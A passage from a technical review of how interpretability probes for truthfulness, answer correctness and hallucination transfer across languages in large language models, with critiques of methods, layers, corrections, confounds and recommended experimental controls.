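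Lower accuracy can't account for all of the calibration error. For the English-trained probe on Llama's MKQA answers, calibration error rose from 0.13 in English to 0.68 in Japanese. Llama's accuracy fell from 38% to 14%, but that drop alone would give a perfectly calibrated probe an error of at most 0.24. The evidence is clearer for the French-trained probe on Spanish MKQA questions, where Llama was nearly as accurate (24%) as in French (27%) and the probe's transfer gap was only 0.04 in AUROC. Its calibration error still rose from 0.11 to 0.54, which looks like a language offset, as in Case A.

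Performance also depends on which token the probe reads. Probes that read the last token of the question, and so can't use any information from the answer, usually ranked answers less well but were better calibrated.

### Hindi, Bengali and Amharic

None of these six languages is short of online text. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) included Hindi, Bengali and Urdu as well as German. They asked four Llama and Mistral models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, about capitals, official languages and which countries places are in. They also used exam questions in every language except Urdu. To predict whether an answer is correct, they used a small neural network with one hidden layer rather than a linear probe.

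When the detector was trained and tested in the same language, its performance usually fell much less from English to the other languages than the accuracy of the models' answers did. A detector trained only on English performed poorly in the other languages, but training on all the languages together largely fixed this. A weak signal, as in Case C, therefore can't be the main cause of the poor transfer, because the activations contained information that a detector could use once it was trained on labelled examples in the target language.

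Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, reports much better transfer to Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many people in India use in messages. Singh made the Hinglish text from 2,242 Hindi items, each with a passage and a question, by replacing about 40% of the nouns, verbs and other content words with English translations from a dictionary. Words missing from the dictionary stayed in Hindi. Singh then used linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish answers faithful to the passage from hallucinated ones.

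| Training language | AUROC on Hinglish, end of prompt | AUROC on Hinglish, end of answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| Hindi | 0.94 to 0.95 | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The transfer gap averages about 0.03 for the English-trained probes and −0.01 for the Hindi-trained ones, so the Hindi probes did slightly better on Hinglish than probes trained on Hinglish. Singh suggests that the Hindi probes benefit from the script and grammar that the synthetic text shares with Hindi, but didn't test this.

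Overlap between training and test items is another possible reason. Every Hinglish item is an altered version of a Hindi one, and Singh trained the Hindi probes on all the Hindi data, including the original of each test item. Singh tested the Hinglish-trained probes on items left out of their training, which is harder.

There were also very few faithful answers. Only 17 of Mistral's 2,242 Hindi answers counted as faithful, and fewer than 1% of its Hinglish answers did. With 20 faithful answers, an AUROC of 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is as large as many of the differences between the probes.

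The small number of faithful answers also raises doubts about the labels. Mistral's English answers were counted as faithful 61% of the time, even though the passage was supposed to contain the answer in every language. Singh counted an answer as faithful if it shared enough words with a reference answer. If Mistral answered a Hindi question correctly but in English, the answer would share almost no words with the Hindi reference, so it would count as hallucinated. Datta and colleagues found that models often answer in English when asked in another language, and wrote prompts to prevent it. Singh's English instructions don't specify a language for the answer. The Hindi-trained probes may therefore partly detect which language the model answers in. This can't explain the English-trained probes' scores, because their training data contain no such contrast. But those probes could have learned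 another cue, such as length, since long answers also score badly on word overlap.

Scores are lower for languages with even less text. In *MULTIHALUDET*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) tested a detector on two sets of questions with correct and hallucinated answers, translated by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the detector's AUROC on activations from Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B.

| Language | HaluEval, Mistral | HaluEval, LLaMA2 | TriviaQA, Mistral | TriviaQA, LLaMA2 |
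|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| French | 0.962 | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.949 |
| Bengali | 0.891 | 0.884 | 0.876 | 0.863 |
| Amharic | 0.785 | 0.762 | 0.758 | 0.734 |

This detector summarises each layer's activations with statistics such as their mean, spread and largest value, processes the sequence of summaries with a small transformer, and combines six further classifiers, so it has no single direction. Alvi and colleagues describe the results as cross-lingual generalisation "without language-specific fine-tuning". However, they evaluate on the combined English and translated sets with five-fold cross-validation, and don't state that the detector for Amharic was trained only on English. If the training folds included Amharic, 0.785 is an own-language score and shows that the signal in Amharic is weak whichever direction a probe uses. Otherwise, it is a transfer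 score, and some of the loss from English might be recoverable.

### Which layers transfer best

Transfer depends strongly on the layer. In a comparison limited to English, Thai and Chinese, Xiao and colleagues' transferred premise probes averaged 53% accuracy at layer 4 of Qwen2.5-7B, barely above chance, and 86% at layer 18. Transfer was best in the middle layers of Llama and somewhat later in Qwen, and it declined in the last layers of both. This fits the different roles of the layers described earlier.

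Datta and colleagues used the final layer, where this profile predicts poor transfer. They followed an earlier study that had found no benefit from other layers, but the choice of layer can matter a great deal when a detector is transferred to another language, even if it makes no difference in the language the detector was trained on. Repeating their experiment with a middle layer might show a smaller loss of accuracy in Bengali and Urdu.

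Kyriakou and colleagues trained a probe that learned how much weight to give each layer. At the last token of the answer, it gave little weight to early layers and more to the middle ones. At the last token of the question, the weights were more even. The weights were similar for all six training languages, and varied less between languages than between random restarts of the training. To test whether the weights mattered, they removed three neighbouring layers at a time. Removing middle layers made the probe worse, while removing later ones sometimes improved transfer, perhaps because the probe had learned features from those layers that were specific to its training language.

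However, equal layer weights worked about as well as learned ones. Each layer adds to a running sum, so neighbouring layers hold much of the same information, and a plain average of all the layers still contains what the middle layers computed. The removal experiments gave nearly the same profile with equal weights, so they are better evidence than the learned weights that the middle layers carry most of the signal that transfers.

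In Singh's results, by contrast, the AUROC of own-language probes rose steeply in the first few layers and then levelled off. The best Hindi-trained probe at the end of Mistral's prompt used layer 2 and reached 0.94 on Hinglish. The model is unlikely to have compared the question with the passage by such an early layer, so the probe more plausibly detects some simple property of the text that correlates with the labels.

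### Shifting and projecting the activations

If an offset causes the failure in the early layers, mean shifting (the correction by Δμ described earlier) should repair it. Xiao and colleagues report the following accuracies for premise probes transferred among English, Thai and Chinese.

| Layer of Qwen2.5-7B | No correction | Means from translations of the same questions | Means from unrelated questions |
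|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53.1% | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 66.3% | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| 17 | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.0% |
| 18 | 86.0% | 86.5% | 86.6% |

At layer 4, the shift recovers over 22 points, so an offset caused a large part of the failure there. At layer 18, it recovers only half a point. The languages may still be far apart at layer 18, but if so, the offset lies mostly in directions that have little effect on the probe's output. Xiao and colleagues also tried about 7,000 unrelated questions per language from another dataset, which worked nearly as well as the translations. A user with ordinary unlabelled text in the test language could therefore apply the method if the balance of classes is similar.

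Their second method, linear projection, needs parallel questions. To apply an English probe to Khmer, it finds the matrix W that brings the Khmer activations as close as possible to those of the English originals:

W = the matrix that minimises ‖X_English − X_Khmer W‖²

Each row of X is the activation for one question. The method projects a new Khmer activation by, in effect, writing it as a weighted sum of the Khmer training activations and then taking the same weighted sum of their English counterparts. The frozen English probe scores the result. Xiao and colleagues show that this nearly closes the gap with probes trained on the target language at all layers of Qwen2.5-7B.

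It's tempting to conclude that the part of the gap that projection closes and mean shifting doesn't is due to rotation. The algebra doesn't support this. If x is a Khmer activation and w and b are the English probe's weights and constant, the projected activation's score is

(xW)·w + b = x·(Ww) + b

Applying the projection W and then the English probe w is therefore equivalent to applying a new Khmer probe with weights Ww. The training set has fewer than a thousand questions and the activations have 3,584 dimensions, so W can nearly always map each Khmer training activation exactly onto its English original. The new probe then gives each Khmer training question the same score that the English probe gives the original. If the English probe was trained on those originals, as Xiao and colleagues' notation implies, nearly all of these scores have the correct sign.

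Projection produces a Khmer probe trained on correct labels, which carry over from the English questions when they are translated. This probe should do about as well as one trained on Khmer labels, even if the English and Khmer directions were perpendicular. Projection shows that the Khmer activations contain the information and that translated questions can replace Khmer labels, but it doesn't measure how far the direction has rotated.

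Xiao and colleagues found that Khmer-trained probes scored better on other languages projected into the Khmer space than on Khmer itself, which they call weak-to-strong generalisation. They suggest that projection removes noise specific to the higher-resource language, and report that the number of dimensions holding 95% of the variance in English activations fell from 116 to 87 after projection. But a Khmer probe combined with a projection from English is equivalent to an English probe fitted to correct labels, so it would score higher than the Khmer probe does on Khmer simply because the two classes are better separated in English.

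In Qwen2.5-14B, the best accuracies after projection were 88.3% for Thai, 88.6% for Malay, 88.2% for Khmer and 86.6% for Lao. Each came from a probe trained on another language, which did better than the language's own probe. These figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best of several hundred combinations of source language and layer. Even so, accuracy for Khmer is almost as high as for Thai and Malay, so its activations in that model seem to contain nearly as much information about premises.

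Adjusting each feature separately may not be enough to recover the lost accuracy. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) transferred detectors of incorrect answers between English and Arabic in six models. Their features measure how much activations and attention change from layer to layer and how confident the model is in each word. Because word probabilities were lower and more spread out in Arabic, they rescaled every feature in each language to the same bell-shaped distribution. This removes offsets and uneven stretching in individual features, but not changes in how features combine. Transferred detectors still did worse than own-language ones in all six models, by amounts that varied with the model and the direction of transfer. The detector was a small neural network rather than a linear probe, so the result is only weak evidence about concept directions.

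Fine-tuning the model on translation can also raise probe accuracy. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to translate Khmer questions into English, without labels showing which questions were answerable. The average accuracy of premise probes in the best layer rose by 2.3 points to 88%. In Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on translation from Khmer to Thai or from Lao to English raised accuracy in the upper layers by more than 10 points.

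### Why some languages lose more than others

Khmer differs from English in language family, script, the amount of text available and how the tokenizer splits it, so a probe's poor score in Khmer can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Comparing languages that differ in fewer ways makes the cause easier to identify.

Polish and Russian are both Slavic languages with plenty of text, but only Russian uses the Cyrillic alphabet. Kyriakou and colleagues found that English-trained probes had an average transfer gap of 0.06 in Polish and 0.07 in Russian, while French-trained probes averaged about 0.04 in both. A change of alphabet alone seems to widen the gap very little when the model was trained on a lot of text in the new alphabet. The Khmer or Amharic script, which is rare in the model's training data, might widen it more. Ramos Fernandez's entailment probes transferred poorly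 to Japanese, but Japanese differs from the other three languages in his study in family as well as script.

The amount of text in the test language doesn't fully explain the gaps either. The French-trained probes have an average gap of 0.02 in Spanish and 0.04 in English, although English has by far the most text. Spanish is more closely related to French, but the difference is small and is reversed in Llama on the MKQA questions, so this is only weak evidence that language family matters.

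Comparing Thai with Lao nearly isolates the effect of the amount of text, because the languages are closely related and have similar but distinct scripts, while Lao has much less text. Qwen2.5-7B responded correctly to 20% of the false-premise questions in Thai and under 1% in Lao. In the 14B model, the best projected probes differed by less than two points between the two languages. A shortage of text therefore appears to harm a model's answers much more than what a probe can recover from its activations, although the two results come from models of different sizes and measure different things.

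The effect of tokenization is harder to isolate. Tokenizers probably split Khmer and Amharic words into even more fragments than the French words that Tigges and colleagues blamed for the lack of a pattern in the first layers. That could contribute to poor transfer in the early layers, but it less obviously explains a loss that persists at layer 19. Xiao and colleagues found that the choice of tokens affects transfer more than own-language accuracy. When they averaged the activations over all the tokens of a question instead of using the last one, own-language accuracy fell only from 86.8% to 86.1%, while transferred accuracy fell from 84.0% to 79.5%. The average probably retains more of the wording, which is what differs most between languages.

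Poor translation would also lower scores, but it should affect probes trained in the test language as well as transferred ones, so it contributes more to the drop from English than to the transfer gap. Where researchers have checked, translation quality doesn't follow resource level. A manual check of Datta and colleagues' factual questions found about 92% of the Bengali translations correct and 91% of the German ones. Kyriakou and colleagues tested Polish on human translations of MKQA and on Google's translations of Global-MMLU, and the English-trained probes' gaps were larger on MKQA (0.07 and 0.08) than on Global-MMLU (0.05 and 0.03). The two datasets also contain different questions, so machine translation may still do some harm, but a gap of that size can occur without bad translation.

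Errors in the correctness labels can also differ between languages. Kyriakou and colleagues had native speakers check GPT-4.1's judgements. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 to 0.83 for most languages but 0.65 for Japanese, where GPT-4.1 erred mainly by marking correct answers as wrong. Only about one in eight of the models' Japanese MKQA answers counted as correct, so these errors would leave even fewer correct examples for training or testing a Japanese probe. Labelling errors and the shortage of correct answers may contribute as much to the erratic Japanese results as the language's distance from English.

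## Can a transfer score mislead?

Labelling errors like those in the Japanese data lower a transfer score for reasons unrelated to how the model represents the concept. Other flaws raise the score, and these are easier to miss because the result looks like a success.

### Wording that survives translation

A translated statement keeps features of the original besides its meaning. Numerals and chemical symbols stay the same, as do most names in languages with the Latin alphabet, and every item still follows its template. If any of these features correlates with one label, an English-trained probe can classify the translation correctly without detecting truth.

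*How High Is 0.6?* measures how well a classifier can do from wording alone. The classifier receives the single words, pairs of neighbouring words and short character strings in each statement, and trains on the same labelled examples as the probe, without using a language model. Its accuracy on the probe's test set is the floor. The probe's result is then the share of the remaining room that it fills:

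share of headroom = (probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

The table compares this floor with the accuracies that Marks and Tegmark published for their mean-difference probes.

| Training data | Test data | Wording only | Probe, LLaMA-2-13B | Probe, LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger-than and smaller-than statements | Spanish vocabulary (sp_en_trans) | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated Cities | Negated Spanish vocabulary | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
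| Larger-than statements | Smaller-than statements | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first row, the probes fill 94% of the headroom, so wording can't explain their success. But a classifier trained and tested on larger-than statements scores 0.99 from wording alone, because such a statement is usually true if it ends in a small number. The same cue gives the wrong answer for smaller-than statements, which explains the floor of 0.00. The smaller model's 0.07 suggests that its probe had also mostly learned which numbers are large.

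These floors are all within English. The simplest way to build one for another language is to apply the English wording classifier to the translated text. In German, the classifier could use names and symbols that translation leaves unchanged, but in Thai it would have almost no familiar text to use and would score about 0.5. That floor could be too low, because the model may represent the Thai for "than fifty-two" much as it represents the English, and a probe that relied entirely on wording could then still transfer. A researcher should therefore also translate the Thai items back into English and classify the result. For larger-than statements, this second floor would be close to 0.99, so a Thai transfer score of 0.97 would no longer be impressive. The Thai probe used for comparison needs its own floor, from a classifier trained on Thai text.

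Balanced training data can lower the transfer score that a probe could get from shared words alone. Bürger and colleagues trained on statements together with their negations, which have the opposite labels, so "Ajmer" and "Russia" each appear equally often in true and false statements. A classifier that adds up evidence from single words learns nothing from such names. The German result therefore can't come from names alone, though combinations of words from the English originals could still have helped.

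Another check is to probe an untrained model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (*Probing the Geometry of Truth*, 2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and retrained their probes on statements about classes of animals. The AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes weren't finding a pattern already in the tokens. But this check is weaker than the wording floor, because a trained model may carry much more of the wording to the last token than a random one.

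For sentiment, words like *terrible* will often make the floor (the accuracy from wording alone) high in every language. *How High Is 0.6?* describes a similar case. Published probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, but wording alone reached 0.92 to 0.98. The probes might still be detecting something beyond wording, but those conversations can't show it. A cross-lingual sentiment test on reviews full of emotional words would have the same problem.

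### Easy and hard contrasts

The wording floor also doesn't account for cues that a language model has learned and a small classifier hasn't. According to the same paper, character strings from place names explain 61% of the variance in the places' coordinates, so a name's spelling is a strong clue to where the place is. "Ajmer" doesn't look like a Russian name. A model that had never learned where Ajmer is could still represent "The city of Ajmer is in Russia" as unlikely, and a probe that detects this mismatch would also work in German, because the name is the same.

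A transfer score can depend heavily on the choice of contrast. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on English prompts to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and applied them to nine other languages. With ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts, the AUROC was 1.000 in French and 0.977 in Amharic. With harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, it was 0.993 in French but only 0.561 in Amharic. Translation quality doesn't fully explain the pattern, since Telugu and Vietnamese scored about the same when translated back into English, yet Telugu lost 0.208 and Vietnamese 0.019. However, the harmful prompts and the layer (13 and 23 of 28) also differed between the two conditions, and the description of the harder set is inconsistent because it calls even the "harmful" prompts safe. Balani and Panda didn't train probes in each language,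 so the Amharic signal could be weak or could lie along a different direction. The comparison is still a good reason not to rely on easy contrasts, because a loss of 0.02 on them didn't rule out a much larger loss on harder ones.

For truth, a hard negative is a false statement that fits everything except the facts. "The city of Ajmer is in Pakistan" is harder than the version with Russia, because the name would suit either India or Pakistan. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is harder still, since Sydney and Australia often appear together. The most controlled items use the same words in both versions:

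- Lyon is in France and Osaka is in Japan.
- Lyon is in Japan and Osaka is in France.

A classifier that counts single words can't tell "The room was good, not terrible" from "The room was terrible, not good", in English or in translation. A probe that only adds up the sentiment of individual words would also give both sentences the same score.

Hard items also lower the scores of probes trained in the target language, so the transfer gap on those items is the measure to report. If the English probe and a Hindi-trained probe both get an AUROC of 0.75 on the Lyon and Osaka items in Hindi, the difficulty of the items is a better explanation for the score than a difference between the languages.

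### Scores that are too low

Suppose that translation errors make a share e of the test labels wrong, at random and equally often in two balanced classes. Both accuracy and AUROC then move towards 0.5:

observed score = 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (true score − 0.5)

In Datta and colleagues' Bengali questions, about 8% of the translations were wrong. If half of such errors change the label, 4% of the labels are wrong (e = 0.04), and a probe that should score 0.95 would score about 0.91. Wrong labels in the Bengali training data would affect only the Bengali-trained probe. They could lower its score and make the transfer gap look smaller than it is.

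Facts that the model doesn't know have a similar effect. If the model knows a share k of the facts in the test language and a probe guesses on the rest, then

accuracy = 0.5 + k × (accuracy on known facts − 0.5)

If the model knows 60% of the facts (k = 0.6), an English-trained probe that gets 95% of the known facts right scores 77% overall, and an own-language probe that gets 98% right scores about 79%. The gap is 3 points on known facts but less than 2 overall, although each probe's direction is the same in both cases. Gaps are therefore easier to compare between languages as ratios of accuracy above chance. In this example, the English-trained probe retains 94% of the own-language probe's accuracy above chance, however many facts the model knows.

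Researchers could instead test only on facts that the model can recall, but it isn't obvious how to identify them. Filtering by the model's English answers keeps facts that it can't recall in Thai. Filtering by its Thai answers may remove too many, as the Arabic results for Llama-3B suggest. It would be reasonable to report results for the full set and for the facts that the model gets right in both languages.

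A shifted threshold can also lower accuracy, as in Case A.

### When the source probe fails at home

A transferred score is meaningless if the probe doesn't work in the language it was trained on. This is unlikely for a truth probe trained on English, but it matters for studies that compare many source languages. Rahbar applied the grammaticality probe from each of 17 languages to the other 16, for 272 ordered pairs. Accuracy fell as the languages' syntax became more different, with a correlation of −0.66. If the probes work in their own languages, this suggests that languages with similar grammar share more of their representation.

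However, probes also tended to be less accurate in their own languages when those languages were farther, on average, from the rest (a correlation of −0.74). The four languages with probes at or below chance (Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic) are among the five most distant. Without them, the correlation between transfer and distance weakens to −0.47, and distance explains 22% of the variance in transfer instead of 43%.

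Rahbar doesn't claim that the failing probes caused half of the effect. Removing the most distant languages also narrows the range of distances, which weakens a correlation by itself. The sample has no equally distant languages with working probes, so the two explanations can't be separated. The same ambiguity could affect results for truthfulness and correctness probes, where languages further from English often have both weaker own-language probes and poorer transfer.

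A probe at chance doesn't prove the direction is useless, either. Rahbar steered the model with the direction from each language, including the four that failed. On average over the other 16 languages, every direction raised the model's preference for grammatical sentences more than random directions of the same size did.

The steering results also show how easily treating language pairs as independent can exaggerate the evidence. The benefit of steering seemed to decline with distance, with p = 0.0006 across the 272 pairs, but each language appears in 32 of those pairs. When Rahbar shuffled the 17 languages instead of the pairs, p rose to 0.155. The trend in transfer accuracy remained significant under the same test.

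### Does an English truth probe detect truth in English?

Even a truthfulness probe that transfers perfectly from English to Hindi detects only what it detects in English, and researchers disagree about what that is. Some results suggest a single direction for truth, while others suggest several directions that each work for particular tasks.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on new ones from layer 4 onwards. But from layer 4 to layer 10 it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, and it handled both kinds of statement well only in the middle layers. A near-perfect English score from an early layer is therefore poor evidence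 that a probe detects truth. Bürger and colleagues used layer 12 of a closely related model, which falls in the transition between those early layers and the middle ones, so their German result might have been different a few layers later.

Transfer scores also depend on the type of task. The probe trained on simple city statements did poorly on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on five-city lists reached an AUROC of 0.82 on these statements, so the activations did contain information about them, but a probe trained on two-city lists reached only 0.57. Yet a probe trained on one-step calculations, such as "37 + 15 = 52", averaged 0.96 on simple, negated and combined city statements at layer 25. Some of the signal seems to be general, since the calculations and city statements share almost no wording.

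Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions. In a cross-lingual test with translated instructions, the model might follow the instruction in English but not in Khmer. The English activations would then come from evaluating the statement and the Khmer ones only from processing it, and poor transfer could reflect that difference.

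Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* whether true and false statements remain separable when their wording changes. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on the altered text in ten models. On a simple true-or-false dataset, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was at least 0.96 on the original statements and fell as the altered text became less probable under the model. Translation lowered it more than this trend would suggest, since the translated statements were almost as probable as the originals.

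The French probes were trained on French examples, so this is a loss in own-language separability, as in Case C, and not a failure of transfer. Some of the loss may come from the machine translations. The choice of layer may also have contributed, because Haller and colleagues chose the best layer on the original English and used it for every version. On multiple-choice exam questions, separability declined about as quickly even when they kept only questions the model had answered correctly, so missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause.

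Probes for the correctness of a model's own answers seem even more specific to their task. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues trained such probes on seven English datasets in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025). Probes for three sets of general-knowledge questions transferred to one another, but those for biology and mathematics mostly didn't transfer. Most pairs of probe directions in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct had a cosine below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues call near-orthogonal. That description is too strong for the higher values, because random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.05. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower cosines, with none above 0.31 between directions for science, biology and misconception questions in any of five models.

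These results limit what an English-trained correctness probe can show about language. If an English general-knowledge probe failed on Khmer biology questions, the change of subject alone might explain it. The results are less damaging for statement probes, which don't depend on how the model answers questions. A model can use different methods for biology and arithmetic questions, and the signs that its answer is going wrong may differ too.

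Bao and colleagues found more general truth directions. They trained probes on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Beating chance is a weak standard, but the trend suggests that some failures come from the model rather than the probing method. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or". Bao and colleagues report that the probes generalised to question answering, though Poulis and colleagues describe that result as weaker.

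The findings about model size may be compatible, even though Llama 3.1 70B was the least robust model in tests by Haller and colleagues. They retrained the probe on altered text, while Bao and colleagues kept the original probe. A larger model could represent truth more consistently across negation and still lose more of the signal when a statement has typos.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that a model has directions of varying generality, which could reconcile the two sides. Probes trained on one kind of truth often transferred poorly to others, but a probe trained on all of them together worked well. A cosine adjusted for the uneven spread of activations predicted almost all of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine explained only 35% in Azizian and colleagues' study. The experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast is a reason to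 be careful with ordinary cosines between languages as well.

If some truth directions are more general than others, a cross-lingual test should change the topic and the language separately and together. Suppose a probe trained on English statements about cities scores 99% on new English statements about cities, 94% on other topics in English, and 97% on German statements about cities. If the two losses added up, it would score about 92% on other topics in German. A score of 75% would suggest that features specific to city statements had transferred to German but the more general truth direction had not. Without the test on other topics in German, the 97% would look like successful transfer of truth.

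### Controls for a sound cross-lingual test

None of these controls requires a new kind of probe:

1. Split the data by fact, so that every translation and negation of a statement falls on the same side, together with its true or false counterpart. Hold out at least one whole topic as well.
2. Train an own-language probe on the same number of facts as the English one, and score both on the same test items. If the own-language probe is near chance, treat the transfer result as uninformative.
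3. Train two English probes on separate halves of the data, to measure sampling noise.
4. Report two wording floors for each language, one from the translated text and one from the same text translated back into English. Run the probes on a randomly initialised copy of the model too.
5. Include hard negatives with the same vocabulary as the positives, and keep the layer and the positive examples the same when comparing them with easy negatives.
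6. Choose the layer using English data only, and confirm that the English probe works there on negated statements and on an unseen topic. Then report the other layers, in case the best one differs by language.
7. Give accuracy with the original English threshold, accuracy after mean subtraction on balanced data, and AUROC.
8. Have native speakers check the translated labels, including a sample of the items that the probe gets wrong. A translator can turn "not bad" into a phrase that means merely acceptable in one language and good in another.
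9. Use the same instruction for every statement, or none, and report results separately for facts that the model answers correctly in both languages.
10. Treat languages as the units when testing for a trend with distance or resources. With an English-trained probe and four test languages, there are only 24 ways to match the scores to the languages, so even a perfect trend has a one-sided p-value of about 0.04.

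## Does transfer show that a concept is independent of language?

Suppose an English-trained truth probe passes all of these checks in Hindi and works best in the middle layers. The model may have one concept of truth, which it applies to whatever language it is reading, but at least two other ways of handling languages would produce the same result.

### Three accounts of the middle layers

The middle layers might represent truth in a neutral space that is not specific to any language. The model would convert English, Hindi and Thai into that space without privileging any of them.

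The space might instead be based on English. Many models learn mostly from English text, so a model could form its concepts from English and process Hindi text by mapping it to activations close to those for the English translation.

The model might instead have a separate truth direction for each language. These directions could still be partly aligned, because languages share names, loanwords and subject matter.

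A simple calculation shows where the accounts differ. Suppose that there is a central direction, and that each language's truth direction has a cosine of a with it. If the parts that don't lie along the centre are perpendicular from one language to the next, then

cos(language 1, language 2) = a₁ × a₂

In an English-shaped space, the central direction is the English one, so a is 1 for English. If a is 0.8 for German and 0.6 for Thai, those are also their cosines with the English direction, while the German and Thai directions have a cosine of only 0.48 with each other. In a neutral space, a can be below 1 for English too, so English has no special advantage as a source. With separate representations, there is no central direction, and each cosine depends on how similar the two languages are.

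| Account | Transfer from English | Transfer between two other languages | Lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral space | Good | As good as from English, if the model knows the languages equally well | Weak signal, but a small transfer gap from any source |
| English-shaped space | Good where the model maps the language well onto English | Worse than from English | Larger gap, because the mapping is poor |
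| Separate, partly aligned | Depends on similarity to English | Best between similar languages | Better from a close relative than from English |

Good transfer from English to German doesn't distinguish a language-neutral space from one shaped by English, because the German direction is close to the English one in both. It also doesn't rule out separate representations, because a probe can still score well after a large rotation, as in Case B.

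Comparisons between languages other than English are more informative. The formula implies that

cos(English, German) × cos(English, Thai) / cos(German, Thai) = (a for English)²

Sampling noise multiplies the right-hand side by the cosine between two English probes trained on separate data. If English is the centre, the ratio should therefore equal that cosine; a smaller ratio means the centre lies elsewhere. Li and colleagues computed cosines only between English and other languages, so the ratio can't be calculated from their results. For the entailment probes of Ramos Fernandez, the cosines among English, Spanish and Dutch are all about 0.7 to 0.8, so the ratio is roughly 0.75, but he had no second English probe from which to calculate the cosine needed for comparison.

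Even a ratio that suggested an English centre would be ambiguous, since English could be nearest to the centre of a neutral space just because the model has learned it best. Transfer scores are weak evidence against an English centre. French-trained correctness probes had smaller average gaps in Polish and Russian than English-trained probes, and no source language should do better than English if English is the centre.

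### Moving a concept from one translation to another

Activation patching can test whether a model uses the same representation of a concept in several languages. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied it to word translation in Llama 2 7B. Each prompt contained five example translations, followed by a new word to translate. In a typical pair, the first prompt was for translating the German word for *book* into Italian, and the second was for translating the French word for *lemon* into Chinese. The researchers copied the last token's activation from the German–Italian run into the French–Chinese run, one layer at a time, and repeated this for 200 pairs.

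When the last token's activation was copied at any layer up to 11, the model still wrote the Chinese for *lemon*. At layers 12 to 16 it tended to write *limone*, the Italian for *lemon*, and at later layers *libro*, the Italian for *book*. The activation evidently specifies the output language several layers before it specifies the concept, so the language can change while the concept stays the same.

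This doesn't show that *book* has the same representation in every language, because the model might have separate German and French versions and a translation step for each pair of languages. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the activations for a word over five prompts, with the input in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They put the average into the French–Chinese prompt at the word to be translated, from a chosen layer onwards. The model then gave the Chinese for *book* a higher probability than it did with activations from a single German prompt. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages gave no such gain. Five other models, including Llama 2 70B and the more multilingual Aya 23 8B, also improved when the average covered several languages.

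One of the five input words was the correct answer, the Chinese word, so part of the gain could come from copying. To avoid this problem, a second experiment by Dumas and colleagues had the model write English definitions from activations averaged across languages other than English. These definitions were slightly more similar to dictionary definitions than those the model wrote from a single language's activations.

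They argue that if each language had its own representation of a concept, the average would be an incoherent mixture, so the average's success is evidence that the representation is independent of language. This follows if the separate representations are unrelated, but not if they are partly aligned. Suppose the vectors for *book* in any two languages have a cosine of 0.5. The average of five such vectors then has a cosine of about 0.65 with the vector in a sixth language, because averaging shrinks what is particular to each language and keeps what they share. The gain from averaging is good evidence that the languages share a component that the model can use. It doesn't show that this component is the whole concept, or that it is neutral between languages, because averaging five rough translations into English would also produce a better English translation.

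The concepts were also very simple, as Dumas and colleagues acknowledge. A truth value is a different kind of concept because it belongs to a whole statement, and no word in the statement names it.

### How English are the middle layers?

The logit lens applies a model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer, which shows the token that activation makes most likely. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) used it to look for English inside four models as they wrote in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the English words for *eau* (water), *lac* (lake) and *soleil* (sun) appeared in earlier layers than the French ones. Grammatical words such as *du* and *le* didn't appear in English first. Across 720 sentences per model, English most often came first for nouns and verbs. The pattern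 was strongest in Gemma-2-27B and weakest in Aya-23-35B, whose training covered the most languages.

The lens always returns some token, so a neutral concept that was slightly closer to English than to other languages would decode as an English word every time. Decoding *water* from the middle of a French sentence therefore shows that the activation is closer to *water* than to *eau*, but not whether the space is organised around English or is neutral with a slight bias towards it.

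Schut and colleagues also tried steering. For each of 72 words, they built a vector from ten sentences in each language and added it while the model wrote, together with a second vector for the desired output language. A trial succeeded if the output was coherent and contained the word. Vectors built from English sentences worked better than those from any other language, including the output language. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence against a universal space, in which vectors from all languages should work about equally well.

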